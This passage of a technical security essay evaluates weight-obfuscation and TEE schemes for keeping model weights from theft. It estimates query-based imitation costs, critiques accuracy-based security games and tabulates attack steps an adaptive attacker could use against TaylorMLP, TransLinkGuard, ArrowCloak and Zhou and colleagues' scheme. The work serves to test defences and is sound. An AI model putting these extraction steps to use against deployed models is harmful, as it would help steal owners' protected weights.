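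With this little data, the stolen weights help a lot. The difference is smaller for the larger Qwen model, perhaps because a better base model has less to learn, but three models with single training runs are too few to establish a trend.

The 1 percent limit probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve, because nobody can limit queries on a device the attacker controls. For MNLI, 1 percent is about 3,900 of 393,000 examples. In the ArrowCloak tests, GPT2-Base took 0.725 seconds per input. At that speed, labelling 3,900 examples takes 47 minutes, and labelling 393,000 takes 3.3 days.

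The attacker would still need suitable texts to label, which could be hard to find for a specialised model. For common tasks such as judging sentiment, they could collect texts from the web or generate them with another model. Anyone claiming security should therefore report how accurate imitation becomes as the number of queries grows. A scheme that protects a model against someone with 3,900 labels may add nothing against someone with 393,000, because that many labels might be enough to imitate the model without its weights.

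These experiments concern classification, where each answer is a single label. They don't show how hard it is to imitate everything a chatbot can do. That would require far more varied queries, although each answer would also give the student model more information.

### Measuring theft by accuracy

Zhou and colleagues define their own game in terms of the surrogate. The attacker builds it from the public base model, a little labelled data and up to T views of each matrix, and wins if

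accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of original − δ

with δ = 0.05, or five percentage points.

This counts a shuffled copy with the right accuracy as stolen, which avoids the main problem with matrix distance. It also includes the public base model and repeated key changes, which both helped real attacks. But it excludes attackers who tamper with the protocol, as in the attack on precomputed noise.

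The fixed margin is also a problem. If imitation alone gets within five points of the original, the attack succeeds against every scheme, including one that keeps the whole model in the TEE. An attack can also fail even when its surrogate is far more accurate than one built by imitation alone. When Zhou and colleagues attacked their extended scheme on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the SST-2 surrogate scored nearly 16 points above the black-box baseline but 27 points below the white-box result. This counts as a failed attack, although some of the 16 points may have come from the obfuscated weights and not just from a weak baseline.

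A better measure would compare two attackers with the same number of queries and about the same computing budget, only one of whom sees the obfuscated weights. A scheme would be secure if, for every attacker A who sees the weights, there were an imitator I who doesn't, such that

average accuracy of A's surrogate ≤ average accuracy of I's surrogate + ε

This statement resembles the virtual-black-box definition but covers only the surrogate's accuracy, not everything someone could compute from the code. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't directly rule it out for trained models. To prove it, a designer would have to show that an attacker who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem cryptographers already believe is hard.

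Zhou and colleagues have a proof of this form, but it only relates obfuscation schemes to one another. If an attacker can break a scheme that adds a low-rank mask and then shuffles the columns, someone who has only the masked matrix can shuffle its columns with their own random key, which produces exactly what that attacker would have seen, and run the same attack. So the combined scheme is at least as hard to break as the mask alone. This guarantee is useful only if the mask is secure by itself, which it isn't, because Collapse broke it.

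### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Until someone has such a proof, tests are the main evidence, and their value depends on the attacker they use. An adaptive attacker knows the whole design except the secret keys and builds an attack for it. Several designers instead tested their schemes against attackers who ignored the new defence or had prepared for an older one.

| Scheme | Attacker in the designers' tests | Step an adaptive attacker would add |
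|---|---|---|
| TaylorMLP | retrained W from random values | solve for W from the coefficients |
| TransLinkGuard | trained the shuffled copy | match rows with the public model |
| ArrowCloak | matched columns directly | remove the shared direction first |
| Extended scheme of Zhou and colleagues | ran Collapse unchanged | estimate the mixing matrices |

For the extended scheme, one construction that Zhou and colleagues give shows where an adaptive attacker could start. It mixes two private columns, w₁ and w₂, into

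w₁ + βw₂ and αw₁ + (1 + αβ)w₂

Each pair of columns has only two secret numbers, α and β, so a 768-column matrix has 768 secret numbers, plus the secret pairing and order. The attacker also knows that w₁ has a coefficient of exactly 1 in the first released column, which helps fix its scale. The full scheme also mixes the rows and adds masks, which the attacker would have to undo before using these facts.

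To find out why an attack fails, a tester can reveal one secret at a time. For the extended scheme, they could first give the attacker the row-mixing matrix, then the column pairs, then α and β. If the attack still fails with all the secrets, it is badly built, and its failure is not evidence that the scheme is secure. If it succeeds once the attacker knows the row-mixing matrix, the scheme's security depends on how accurately an attacker can estimate that matrix. The tester can add errors to the true matrix to measure how accurate the estimate must be.

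The same test should measure each stage of recovery as well as the final accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues did for their attack on the older operations. A weak imitator makes a scheme look leaky and a weak attacker makes it look safe, so the test should also give both the same queries and equally careful training, and repeat both attacks with several random seeds.

Outside researchers should attack a standalone scheme before an owner uses it, because the owner can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who has released a model with TaylorMLP can't protect it by switching to another scheme later. With a TEE, an owner can change the scheme for future use, but an attacker may have kept every matrix the GPU received before the change.
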